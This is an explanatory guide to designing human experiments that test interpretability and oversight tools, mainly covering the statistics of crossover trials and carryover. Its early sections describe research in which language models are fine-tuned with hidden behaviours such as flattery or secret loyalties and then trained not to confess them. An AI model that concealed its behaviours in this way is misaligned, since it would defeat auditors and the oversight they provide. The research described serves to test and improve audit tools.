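# How to design human studies of interpretability and oversight tools

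## What these studies test and why they need people

Interpretability and oversight tools are meant to help people judge AI models. An interpretability tool is software that shows or describes what a model computes, such as which inputs or internal features drove an output. An oversight tool is any aid that helps a person judge a model or its output, such as an AI-written critique, a debate between two models or a record of a model's reasoning. The claim behind both is that people find more real flaws with the tool than without it, and testing that claim takes an experiment with people. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "human uplift study" for an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. A test of a flaw-finding tool has the same design, but measures the effect of access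 to the tool.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents an interpretability tool that turns a language model's activations into sentences. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, and people cannot read them directly. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line where that word belonged. But some descriptions are false and mention phrases that appear nowhere in the text. An auditor with this tool has more to read, and some of it is wrong, so it isn't obvious that the tool will help them find more flaws.

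CriticGPT is an oversight tool, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote a Python function that should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with the directory's path. CriticGPT's comment explained that this check would let through a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", or a symbolic link, and it suggested a safer check. A reviewer who reads this comment only has to verify the problem instead of having to think of it unprompted. But CriticGPT also reports bugs that do not exist, and a reviewer who believes one is worse off than before.

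### Why the tool's output is not enough

Inspecting a tool's output may not show whether the tool helps its user, even though it would be cheaper than running a study with people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent search for the behaviors with different tools. Some tools produced accurate evidence when the researchers judged their output alone, yet did not raise the agent's success rate. The agent used the tool too little, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. Success rates for an AI agent are weak evidence about how human auditors would perform, but people could easily fail in the same three ways, and inspecting the tool's output would not reveal those failures.

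Researchers seldom run the test with people. The best-known count comes from explainable AI, the field that builds explanations of what models do. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to design a keyword search of Scopus, a database of academic literature. The search excluded review articles, workshop papers and papers not in English, and returned 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also used terms suggesting human testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 and set 16 aside as off topic. They found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. The other 109 had not, in some cases because the researchers considered their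 method explainable by design.

The 0.7% is probably too low. The narrower search required a word like "user" or "human" closely followed by one from a short list ("test", "trial", "interview" and so on), and "study" was not on the list. The search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues respond that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which evaluated the method with users. The true share is uncertain, but on any of these figures most papers did not test their methods with people.

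The quality of the 128 evaluations is also a concern. In many, participants answered little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or compared the new method with a plainly worse one, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. In many, the participants were college students, although the tools were intended for pilots, doctors or security experts, and several relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues compare the situation to a drug company selling a drug without clinical trials.

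### Liking a tool, predicting a model, finding its flaws

Asking people a yes-or-no question about explainability measures their opinion. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and sorted them by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability, or the joint performance of person and AI. Only 15 looked at whether explanations help people detect undesired behavior in a model. Across the studies, explanations made people feel they understood the model better, but tests of their actual understanding gave mixed results.

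A satisfaction survey alone can fail to show whether explanations help people perform better. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers solve chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got usable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The usable explanations improved play on later puzzles but did not make people more satisfied than the empty ones did. The researchers conclude that most explanations, good or bad, raise satisfaction compared with none.

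Asking people to predict what a model will do is a harder test than asking whether they like it, but predicting is a different skill from finding flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. People who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were best at guessing its predictions. Yet seeing the workings made people worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and an experiment that measured only prediction would have missed this. The researchers attributed the effect to information overload, because the difference almost disappeared when a note on the screen flagged the unusual apartments.

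The gap can also run the other way. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) studied systems that recommend items to groups. Text explanations went with better error detection but made almost no difference on questions about what would happen if the inputs changed. People with text explanations averaged 91% at detecting errors (82% without), 54% on the what-if questions (52% without), and 81% at simulating the system (73% without). Success on one task is a poor guide to success on another, so a study that claims people find more flaws needs to count the flaws they find.

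### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a research group has built a tool that describes a model's activations and wants to know whether it helps auditors. The group recruits 24 auditors, who are the participants. It prepares eight models with one flaw in each and divides them into two task sets of four, set X and set Y. In the tool condition, an auditor can chat with the models and use the tool. In the comparison condition, the auditor can only chat. The time limit is the same in both. At the end the auditor writes down what is wrong with each model, and the group counts how many of the four flaws the auditor has identified. That count, from 0 to 4, is the outcome measure. (False alarms, meaning reports of flaws that are not there, and the auditor's confidence also matter, but the count is enough to begin with.)

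Each part can undermine the conclusion, and Paskov and colleagues group these problems under three kinds of validity. Internal validity is whether the comparison isolates the effect of the tool. External validity is whether the effect would hold for other people and settings. Construct validity is whether the tasks and measures represent what the researchers care about. Several of the 16 practitioners they interviewed worried about how realistic their tasks were. In flaw-finding studies, this worry is mainly about where the flaws come from.

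### Planted flaws and their cost in realism

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real model, so if an auditor reports nothing, no one can say whether the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore plant flaws in a model or an output so that they know what the auditor should find.

Researchers can plant a flaw in an output simply by editing it. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. Without known bugs to check against, they argue, people who rate critiques respond partly to style, struggle to check obscure claims and overlook serious problems that a critique leaves out. Planting flaws also helps because many unedited answers contain no serious ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted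 errors in some of the ratings. Because the researchers knew which ratings were wrong, they could calculate that the experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Planting a flaw in a model requires further training, called fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of their 56 models one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They trained some models on conversations that displayed the behavior and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained all 56 models not to confess to the behavior when asked.

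Planted flaws can differ from natural ones in important ways. The planted bugs in the CriticGPT study were harder to catch and more severe than those in a comparison set of natural bugs, but that set was easy because it included only bugs that a person had already caught. Planting a flaw in a model may also leave traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few words of unrelated text. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at naming the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on the details. A tool could therefore look excellent in a study of planted flaws because it picks up traces that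 natural flaws don't leave. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behavior.

The size of the problem depends on how researchers train the flaw in. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still did far better on some versions than others, and the more realistic training often produced quirks that were harder to find.

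The bias can also make the tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behavior can damage the rest of the model. In one published collection, the models' written reasoning scored 47% as high for naturalness as the original model's. When they retrained the models with a gentler method, a tool that reads activations as words improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They recommend checking that the planted behavior appears reliably, that general ability survives, and that the model's text and activations still resemble the original's.

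In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result. They took three kinds of tool that had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors and tried them on behaviors that had arisen naturally, and none gave any advantage. Their explanation is that a planted quirk shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, whereas a natural behavior is usually caused by something in the prompt, and the tools rarely reveal which part. One reason for caution is that the users were AI agents. Another is that they had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behavior, so the task differed from the earlier audits as well as the origin of the flaws. Still, researchers need a further argument to extend a good result on planted flaws to natural ones, and that argument is easier to make if they planted the flaws in several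 different ways.

### Random assignment and the two basic designs

If the 24 auditors could choose whether to use the tool, the most motivated might choose it, and their higher scores would be weak evidence that the tool helped. With random assignment, for example from a shuffled list, skill, experience and motivation differ between the groups only by chance, which statistical analysis can account for.

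In a parallel-group design, each participant works in only one condition, and the researchers compare the groups. For example, twelve auditors would get the tool and twelve would not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this design in their first experiment, randomly assigning 1,250 people to five conditions. *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* describes the design as usable in almost any situation but says it needs larger samples than other designs. Auditors vary a great deal in skill, so with twelve to a group, two or three exceptional people on one side could hide the tool's effect or produce a difference that the tool didn't cause.

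In a crossover design, every participant works in every condition, in a randomly assigned order. Each block of work is called a period, and the order of the conditions is called a sequence. The researchers compare each auditor's score with the tool to the same auditor's score without it, so a brilliant auditor raises both scores instead of favoring one condition. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, note that a crossover trial can in theory achieve the same precision as a parallel-group trial with half as many participants or fewer, because two measurements of one person usually differ less than measurements of two people. The risk is that the first period affects how the auditor performs in the second.

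Either design produces an estimate with some uncertainty. In an invented example from Li and colleagues, ten participants score on average 8.7 points higher under one treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 to 10.2 and a p-value below 0.001. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many valid uses, captures the true effect 95% of the time. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against misreading it as the probability that the tool is useless. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, such errors are common even among people with advanced statistical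 training.

The research group with the 24 auditors chooses a crossover. It splits them at random into four groups of six:

| Auditors | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Set X with the tool | Set Y without it |
| 6 | Set Y with the tool | Set X without it |
| 6 | Set X without the tool | Set Y with it |
| 6 | Set Y without the tool | Set X with it |

Twelve auditors use the tool in the first period and the other twelve use it in the second. Each set appears equally often in each period and each condition. No auditor sees the same model twice, because they would already know about any flaw they had found the first time. Each auditor gets two scores between 0 and 4, one with the tool and one without.

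## The two-period crossover and its arithmetic

The research group with the 24 auditors borrowed its design from medicine, where it has a long history. The James Lind Library's *Crossover tests*, a list of early experiments, includes a comparison of Turkish and English rhubarb that C. H. Parry published in 1786. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published a trial from Kalamazoo, Michigan, in which the same patients took different sleeping drugs on different nights. Senn (2017) argues that this trial deserves a place in the history of clinical trials, and it has one in the history of statistics too. In 1908 the statistician who wrote as "Student" used its data to illustrate what became the t-test, a method for judging whether a difference between averages is larger than chance would easily produce. (According to *The First t-Test*, Student's version of the data had a mislabelling in it and gave the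 wrong year for the original paper.)

Crossovers are a minority of medical trials, and their share is probably shrinking. The *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a set of reporting standards for crossover trials (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), cites three reviews of the randomized trials in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Crossovers made up 22% of the trials from December 2000, 16% from December 2006 and 8.7% from December 2012.

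### When medicine allows a crossover

*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives three conditions for using a crossover design. The patient's condition should stay stable for the whole trial, the treatment should start working fairly quickly, and its effect should disappear soon after the patient stops taking it. A painkiller for chronic back pain could meet all three, but a cure could not, because the people who took it first would enter the second period healthy. Researchers sometimes use crossovers even when the conditions aren't met. Dwan and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment, where the design remains common even though a woman who becomes pregnant in the first period drops out of the second.

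In its guidance, the FDA, the US drug regulator, asks researchers to use earlier data to establish, before the trial, that it is likely to meet such conditions. It also advises them to use crossovers only if they expect few people to drop out, since someone who leaves after the first period has no second score to compare. Researchers seldom explain why they chose a crossover. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found a stated reason for using the design in only four.

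All three conditions have counterparts in auditing. An auditor's skill should be about the same in both periods, apart from changes such as practice or fatigue that affect everyone alike. This is a reasonable assumption for sessions in the same week, but less so for sessions six months apart. The tool should help within the time available. If auditors need three days to learn it and a period lasts three hours, the study will mostly measure how they cope with unfamiliar software, so the group should train them first. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because auditors keep what they learned from using the tool after the group switches it off.

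Auditing also has something like a cure, because an auditor can't find the same flaw twice. The second task set gets around this.

### The parts of a score

To separate the effect of the tool from everything else that moves an auditor's score, statisticians write the score as a sum:

score = overall mean + person + period + condition + error

They can choose the zero points of these terms freely. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* makes a convenient choice, which in the auditing example works as follows:

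- M, the overall mean, is the average score in the first period without the tool.
- a, the person term, is how far a particular auditor is above or below that average. It is the same in both periods.
- P, the period effect, is how much scores change from the first period to the second for reasons unrelated to the tool. It is positive if practice helps and negative if people get tired.
- T, the tool effect, is how many more flaws an auditor finds with the tool than without it. This is what the group wants to know.
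- The error is whatever remains, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. It averages out to zero.

Leaving out the error, the expected scores are:

| Sequence | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first | M + a + T | M + a + P |
| Tool second | M + a | M + a + P + T |

The model doesn't need a term for the task sets, because each set appears equally often in all four cells and so adds the same amount to each average. It does make three strong assumptions: the tool helps by the same amount in both periods, practice helps both groups equally, and nothing about the first condition affects the second period.

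The reason to use a crossover is the person term, which can be very large. In *Cross-over trials*, Bland reanalyzes an old trial in which 12 patients with angina took the drug pronethalol for four weeks and a placebo for four weeks. On placebo, one patient had 2 attacks and another had 323. When Bland treats the 24 counts as if they came from two separate groups of people, the drug has no detectable effect (p = 0.4). But 11 of the 12 patients had fewer attacks on the drug than on placebo, and a test that compares each patient with themselves gives p = 0.006. The first analysis doesn't detect the effect because the differences between patients are so large.

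### Deriving the two effects

Take each auditor's first-period score and subtract the second-period score. For an auditor who has the tool first, the expected difference is

(M + a + T) − (M + a + P) = T − P

For an auditor who has the tool second, it is

(M + a) − (M + a + P + T) = −T − P

M and a have disappeared from both lines, so an auditor's general skill no longer affects the result.

Now average these differences within each group. Call the average D1 for the tool-first group and D2 for the tool-second group. Subtracting one from the other removes the period effect, because −P appears in both:

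D1 − D2 = (T − P) − (−T − P) = 2T

So the tool effect is half the difference between the two groups' differences, (D1 − D2)/2. Adding them removes the tool effect instead:

D1 + D2 = (T − P) + (−T − P) = −2P

The period effect is therefore −(D1 + D2)/2.

Suppose the 24 auditors produce these invented averages, out of a possible four flaws:

| Sequence | First period | Second period | First minus second |
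|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first (12 auditors) | 2.50 (with tool) | 2.00 (without) | 0.50 |
| Tool second (12 auditors) | 1.50 (without) | 2.50 (with tool) | −1.00 |

Then D1 is 0.50 and D2 is −1.00. The tool effect is (0.50 + 1.00)/2 = 0.75, so auditors find 0.75 more flaws with the tool. The period effect is −(0.50 − 1.00)/2 = 0.25, so they find 0.25 more flaws in the second period, with or without the tool.

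If the study had stopped after the first period, it would have been a parallel-group study with twelve auditors on each side and an estimated effect of 2.50 − 1.50 = 1.00. The second period alone gives 2.50 − 2.00 = 0.50, and the crossover estimate of 0.75 is the average of the two. According to the model, the two estimates differ because the tool-first group had slightly better auditors, who averaged 2.25 over both periods against 2.00 for the others. This chance difference inflates the first estimate and shrinks the second by the same amount, so it cancels out of the average.

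The precision of the 0.75 estimate depends on how much the differences vary between auditors. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* (Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard calculation. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is half the pooled standard deviation of the differences multiplied by √(1/n1 + 1/n2), where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two sequence groups. The standard deviation measures how far the differences typically fall from their own group's average, and pooling combines the two groups' values. With 12 auditors in each group and a pooled standard deviation of 1.2 flaws, the standard error is 0.6 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.245. The estimate is therefore roughly three standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 1.26 flaws and a p-value of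 about 0.006. The tool probably helps, but the interval is too wide to show whether it helps a little or a lot.

The chapter *Crossover trials* does the same calculation on a real trial of a drug for bed-wetting. Seventeen children took the drug for two weeks and then a placebo for two weeks, and twelve took them in the opposite order. The outcome was the number of dry nights out of 14. The average difference, first period minus second, was 2.82 nights in the drug-first group and −1.25 in the placebo-first group. Half the gap between these is 2.04, so the drug gave the children about two more dry nights per fortnight (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 3.31). The period effect was −0.79, or slightly fewer dry nights in the second fortnight, although the data are compatible with no change.

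### What goes wrong when the orders are unbalanced

If everyone works without a new tool first, as a baseline, and then with it, the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice. In the invented study, all 24 auditors would follow the bottom row of the table, and their average would rise from 1.50 to 2.50. The researchers might report that the tool adds a full flaw, but the rise is T + P. The tool could account for 0.75 of it and practice for 0.25, or the tool could be useless and practice could account for all of it. The tool could also add more than one flaw, with fatigue hiding part of the gain. Recruiting more auditors would only make the estimate of T + P more precise.

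One of Bland's examples shows that this can matter on a mental task. In a trial of a homeopathic preparation against mental fatigue, 86 volunteers took the preparation once and a placebo once, and did an accuracy test each time. Bland analyzed the results knowing the two treatments only as A and B. Volunteers who took B first scored 3.0 points higher on A than on B, and those who took A first scored 0.9 points lower on A. The average of these differences is a 1.1-point advantage for A (confidence interval −0.9 to 3.0), so there was no good evidence of any effect. The estimated period effect was larger, with scores 1.9 points higher on the second test (p = 0.05), which Bland reads as weak evidence that people improved with practice. If everyone had taken A second, the researchers would probably have credited A with an advantage of about three points.

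Randomizing the order is not quite enough if the analysis then ignores it. A common shortcut is the plain paired t-test, which takes each person's score with the treatment minus their score without it, averages over everyone, and checks whether the average differs from zero. For a tool-first auditor this difference has an expected value of T − P, and for a tool-second auditor T + P. With n1 auditors in the tool-first group and n2 in the tool-second group, the overall average is

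T − P × (n1 − n2)/(n1 + n2)

With equal groups, the second part is zero and the estimate is correct. With unequal groups, the estimate includes some of the period effect. If 8 of the 24 auditors had the tool first and 16 had it second, with the same averages as before, the paired test would give (8 × 0.50 + 16 × 1.00)/24 = 0.83 instead of 0.75. The half-difference formula would still give 0.75, because it weights the two groups equally regardless of size. In the bed-wetting trial, with groups of 17 and 12, the paired test gives 2.17 nights instead of 2.04.

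These biases are small, as they usually will be unless the groups are very unequal or practice has a large effect. Ignoring the period effect also makes the confidence interval wider than it needs to be, even with equal groups. Tool-first auditors gain 0.50 from the tool on average and tool-second auditors gain 1.00, purely because practice works against the tool in one group and for it in the other. A paired test treats this gap as random variation. Bland recommends allowing for the period effect as a matter of course, on the grounds that "there is nothing to lose", but in the glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues examined, only 19 of 83 reports described an attempt to deal with period effects in the analysis.

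Researchers can easily start with equal groups by using block randomization, which shuffles the assignments within small batches of participants rather than across the whole list. The auditing group has four combinations of order and task set, so it could take its auditors four at a time and shuffle the four combinations within each batch. The groups would then be equal after every fourth auditor, even if recruitment stopped early. *Feasibility of a randomized single-blind crossover trial*, which compared two Parkinson's drugs on a memory test, recommends both block randomization and adjustment for the period effect in a larger trial. In its own data, the adjustment only moved the estimate from 0.023 to 0.020. Dropouts can still make the groups unequal. Bland's trial began with 43 volunteers in each order and ended with 43 and 41, because two people missed the second test.

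### How many participants a crossover saves

The saving depends on r, the correlation between an auditor's two scores. If r is 0, an auditor's score in one period gives no information about their score in the other. If r is close to 1, auditors rank almost the same in both periods.

Let V be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of auditors' scores within one condition. Under the model, a share r of V comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest, 1 − r, comes from error. The remaining derivation needs only three rules. The variance of an average of n independent values is the variance of one value divided by n. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four.

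In a parallel-group study with N participants, each group has N/2 people, and each person has one score. Each group's average has variance V/(N/2), or 2V/N. The estimated effect is the difference between the two averages, so its variance is 4V/N.

In a crossover with N auditors, the person term cancels from each auditor's difference, leaving two errors with variance (1 − r)V each. The difference therefore has variance 2(1 − r)V. Each group's average over N/2 auditors has variance 4(1 − r)V/N, and subtracting one group's average from the other's doubles this to 8(1 − r)V/N. The tool effect is half of that difference between groups, so its variance is a quarter as large, 2(1 − r)V/N.

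For the two designs to be equally precise, these variances must be equal:

2(1 − r)V/N(crossover) = 4V/N(parallel)

N(crossover)/N(parallel) = (1 − r)/2

A two-period crossover needs (1 − r)/2 times as many participants as a parallel-group study, where r is the correlation between a participant's two scores. Even when r is zero, it needs only half as many, because each participant provides two scores.

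That comparison is a little generous to the crossover, because its participants also work twice as long. A fairer opponent might be a parallel-group study in which each auditor works through both task sets in the same condition and gets the average of the two scores. Averaging reduces the error but not the lasting differences between people, so the variance of an auditor's average score is (1 + r)V/2 instead of V. The ratio becomes (1 − r)/(1 + r). The table shows how many auditors each kind of parallel-group study would need to match a crossover with 24:

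| Correlation r | Crossover as a fraction of parallel, (1 − r)/2 | Parallel group, one period each | Parallel group, two periods each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 1/10 | 240 | 216 |

At r = 0 the crossover needs fewer auditors but just as much total working time. At r = 0.8 it needs far less of both, and few research groups could find 216 skilled auditors. The invented study fits the middle row if individual scores have the same standard deviation as the differences, 1.2 flaws. A parallel-group study with 24 auditors and one period would then have a standard error of about 0.49 flaws, twice that of the crossover, and an effect of 0.75 flaws would not be clearly distinguishable from chance.

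An r of 0.8 is not a safe assumption. In the bed-wetting trial, the standard deviation was 2.84 nights between children and 2.32 within them, which implies a correlation of about 0.60. The 29 children therefore gave about as much precision as roughly 145 would have in a parallel-group trial. Bland's analysis of the accuracy test implies a correlation of only about 0.26, so a crossover would need a little over a third as many participants as the equivalent parallel-group study. That trial is closer to auditing because it measured adults' performance on a mental task, but one test of mental fatigue is weak evidence about auditing.

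Flaw-finding studies may have a modest r for two reasons. First, a score out of four is crude, and one lucky guess moves it by a full point. Using more models per set would reduce the role of luck and raise r. Second, the tool may change which skills matter. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* describes the design as ideal for comparing a drug with a slightly modified version of it, because patients who respond well to one are likely to respond well to the other. The same is probably true of auditors using two versions of an interpretability tool. But if chatting with a model takes clever questioning, and using the tool takes patience with long lists of internal features, the best auditors in one condition may be only average in the other. A small pilot study would give a rough idea of r before the group commits to a sample size.

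### Three or more tools

Suppose the group now has three tools, A, B and C, and wants to compare them with each other and with chatting alone, D. Each auditor works through four periods. The four conditions can be arranged in 24 orders, so the group could give every auditor a different order, but four orders are enough to balance the study.

The usual starting point is a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. The rows are sequences and the columns are periods. The simplest way to build one is to shift each row by one step: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. If equal numbers of auditors follow each row, every condition appears equally often in every period. Practice and fatigue then add the same amount to each condition's average and cancel in comparisons between conditions, as P did with two conditions.

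One weakness of the shifted square is that the conditions keep following each other in the same order. B comes straight after A in three of the four rows, and never straight after C or D. If tool A leaves people exhausted, or teaches them something useful, this will affect the results for B. Statisticians ran into this problem early. *Efficiency Resulting from the Use of Balanced Designs* (1938) discusses experiments on children over three terms, and says that one arrangement allows no proper assessment of residual effects, meaning effects left over from earlier treatments.

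Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to build sequences that avoid this. For four conditions, one such design is:

| Auditors | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | D | C |
| 6 | B | C | A | D |
| 6 | C | D | B | A |
| 6 | D | A | C | B |

This is still a Latin square, so every condition appears once in each period. Each condition also comes immediately after every other condition exactly once, which covers all twelve ordered pairs. For example, B follows A in the first row, D in the third and C in the fourth. A condition that helps or harms performance in the next period therefore precedes each of the other conditions equally often. This balance doesn't extend to the condition two periods earlier. The square also doesn't determine which models the auditors examine in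 each period, so the group has to balance the task sets separately.

A single square of this kind works for any even number of conditions. With an odd number, researchers need an even number of squares, according to *Change-over designs* (1970). For three conditions, two squares are enough: ABC, BCA, CAB and their mirror images CBA, ACB, BAC. These cover all six possible orders, and each order gets four of the 24 auditors.

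A four-period sequence takes twice as much of each auditor's time as a two-period one, which gives people more opportunities to drop out. It also requires four task sets, so the group would have to plant flaws in 16 models instead of eight. The FDA's guidance mentions a less demanding variation in which each participant receives only some of the treatments. For example, each auditor could work in two of the four conditions. But four conditions form six pairs, so if the group divided its auditors evenly among the pairs, only four of the 24 would compare any given tool directly with chatting alone.

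## Knowledge that carries over between conditions

The crossover model assumes that the first condition has no effect on the second period. In a drug trial, researchers can often make this true by waiting between periods, which is called a washout. The body clears most drugs at a known rate, and the usual advice is to wait at least five half-lives, when about 3% of the drug is left. In *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, Schmid and Yang (2022) discuss trials in which a single patient switches repeatedly between treatments. If a gap without treatment would be unsafe or take too long, they suggest an "analytic washout", which means ignoring the measurements from the start of each new period. Both methods require knowing roughly how long the effects of the previous treatment last.

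An auditor who discovers a good way to question a model will probably still know it a month later. Unlike with a drug, researchers can't look up how quickly this knowledge fades or directly measure how much is left. People forget some things much faster than others, so it matters what kind of knowledge they bring into the second period.

### What an auditor can keep

The most specific kind of knowledge that carries over is memory of a case. An auditor who worked out that one model flatters its users will recognize that model if it appears again. Facts about the model are a little broader, because they can help even when there is a new flaw to find. The auditor may remember how the model dodges questions, or which of its odd behaviors turned out to be harmless.

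A tool can also teach a search strategy. Suppose the tool's descriptions keep mentioning the user's nationality, and the flaw turns out to be that the model gives worse advice to people from certain countries. The auditor learns to ask the same question while claiming to be different people. This strategy needs only a chat window, so the auditor can still use it after losing the tool. Auditors could pick up general skills, such as keeping better notes or abandoning a hopeless line of questioning sooner, in either condition.

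| What the auditor keeps | New tasks on the same model | A new model | A time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a case | Removes it | Removes it | Weakens it, more slowly for difficult cases |
| Facts about the model | Keep most of it | Removes it, unless the models are related | Weakens it |
| A search strategy | Keep it | Keeps it | Weakens it little |
| General skill | Keep it | Keeps it | Weakens it little |

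The invented study gives each auditor different models in the two periods, which prevents memory of cases from carrying over. Some facts about the model will still carry over if the group made all eight models from the same original, because the models will share most of their behavior. None of the measures in the table stops auditors from reusing a search strategy, which is also the kind of knowledge most likely to differ between the conditions. General skill is less of a concern because, if auditors gain it equally fast with and without the tool, it is part of the period effect, which a crossover cancels.

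### The bias in the estimate

Let K1 be the carryover from working with the tool and K2 the carryover from working without it. Each is the amount by which the first period's condition changes the second period's score. The expected scores become:

| Sequence | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first | M + a + T | M + a + P + K1 |
| Tool second | M + a | M + a + P + T + K2 |

The first-minus-second differences are now

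D1 = T − P − K1

D2 = −T − P − K2

and half the gap between them is

(D1 − D2)/2 = T − (K1 − K2)/2

The crossover estimate therefore equals the true tool effect minus half the difference between the two carryovers. Equal carryovers cancel out of this estimate, but they look like practice because the estimated period effect becomes P + (K1 + K2)/2. Unequal carryovers bias the estimate of the tool effect, and recruiting more auditors doesn't reduce that bias.

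Suppose we score auditors by the share of flaws they find, from 0 to 1. The tool truly adds 0.20. Auditors who had it first keep a strategy worth 0.20 when they go back to chatting, and those who chatted first learned something worth 0.05. With a starting average of 0.40 and no other practice effect, the group would expect these results:

| Sequence | First period | Second period | First minus second |
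|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 0.60 (with tool) | 0.60 (without) | 0.00 |
| Tool second | 0.40 (without) | 0.65 (with tool) | −0.25 |

The estimate is (0.00 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125, well below 0.20. The tool-first auditors do equally well in both periods because they keep everything they learned from the tool, so their half of the study shows no benefit from it.

Carryover usually makes a treatment look less effective, but it can also make it look more effective. Auditors who get used to reading the tool's descriptions might stop thinking up their own questions, and then do worse than beginners when the tool is taken away. If K1 were −0.10 and K2 were still 0.05, the estimate would be 0.275.

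### Why testing for carryover fails

Testing the data for carryover can't rule it out, because the test estimates only how much carryover differs between the two groups. The test adds each auditor's two scores and compares the group averages. Both groups used the tool once and went through both periods, so the expected sum is 2M + 2a + T + P + K1 for a tool-first auditor and 2M + 2a + T + P + K2 for a tool-second auditor. The difference between the group averages therefore estimates K1 − K2.

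Each auditor's sum still includes the person term a, counted twice. With variance V and correlation r as before, one auditor's sum has variance 2(1 + r)V, and the difference between the two groups' average sums has variance 8(1 + r)V/N. For the 24 auditors from before, with r = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.30 (1.2 flaws out of four), the standard error is about 0.21, while the difference to be detected is 0.15. Because the test is weak, researchers have usually run it at the 10% significance level instead of 5%. Even then, it would detect this carryover only about 18% of the time. The study would need roughly 300 auditors to raise that to 80%.

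In 1965 the statistician Grizzle proposed building the test for carryover into the analysis, in what became known as the two-stage procedure. Researchers first test for carryover at the 10% level. If the result isn't significant, they use the ordinary crossover estimate. Otherwise, they discard the second period and compare the groups on the first, which carryover can't have affected. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, recalls that the drug company he joined in 1987 had a program that ran the whole procedure automatically and printed a p-value.

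Freeman showed in 1989 that combining these steps is misleading, even though each sounds reasonable. Senn demonstrates the problem by simulating 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment effect and no carryover. At the 5% level, about 50 of the trials should give a false positive. The crossover analysis gave 50 and the first-period analysis gave 53, so either works properly if researchers use it every time. The two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test falsely detected carryover in 99 trials, and the first-period analysis then found a treatment effect in 48 of them, a false positive rate of nearly 50% in the trials where researchers would rely on it.

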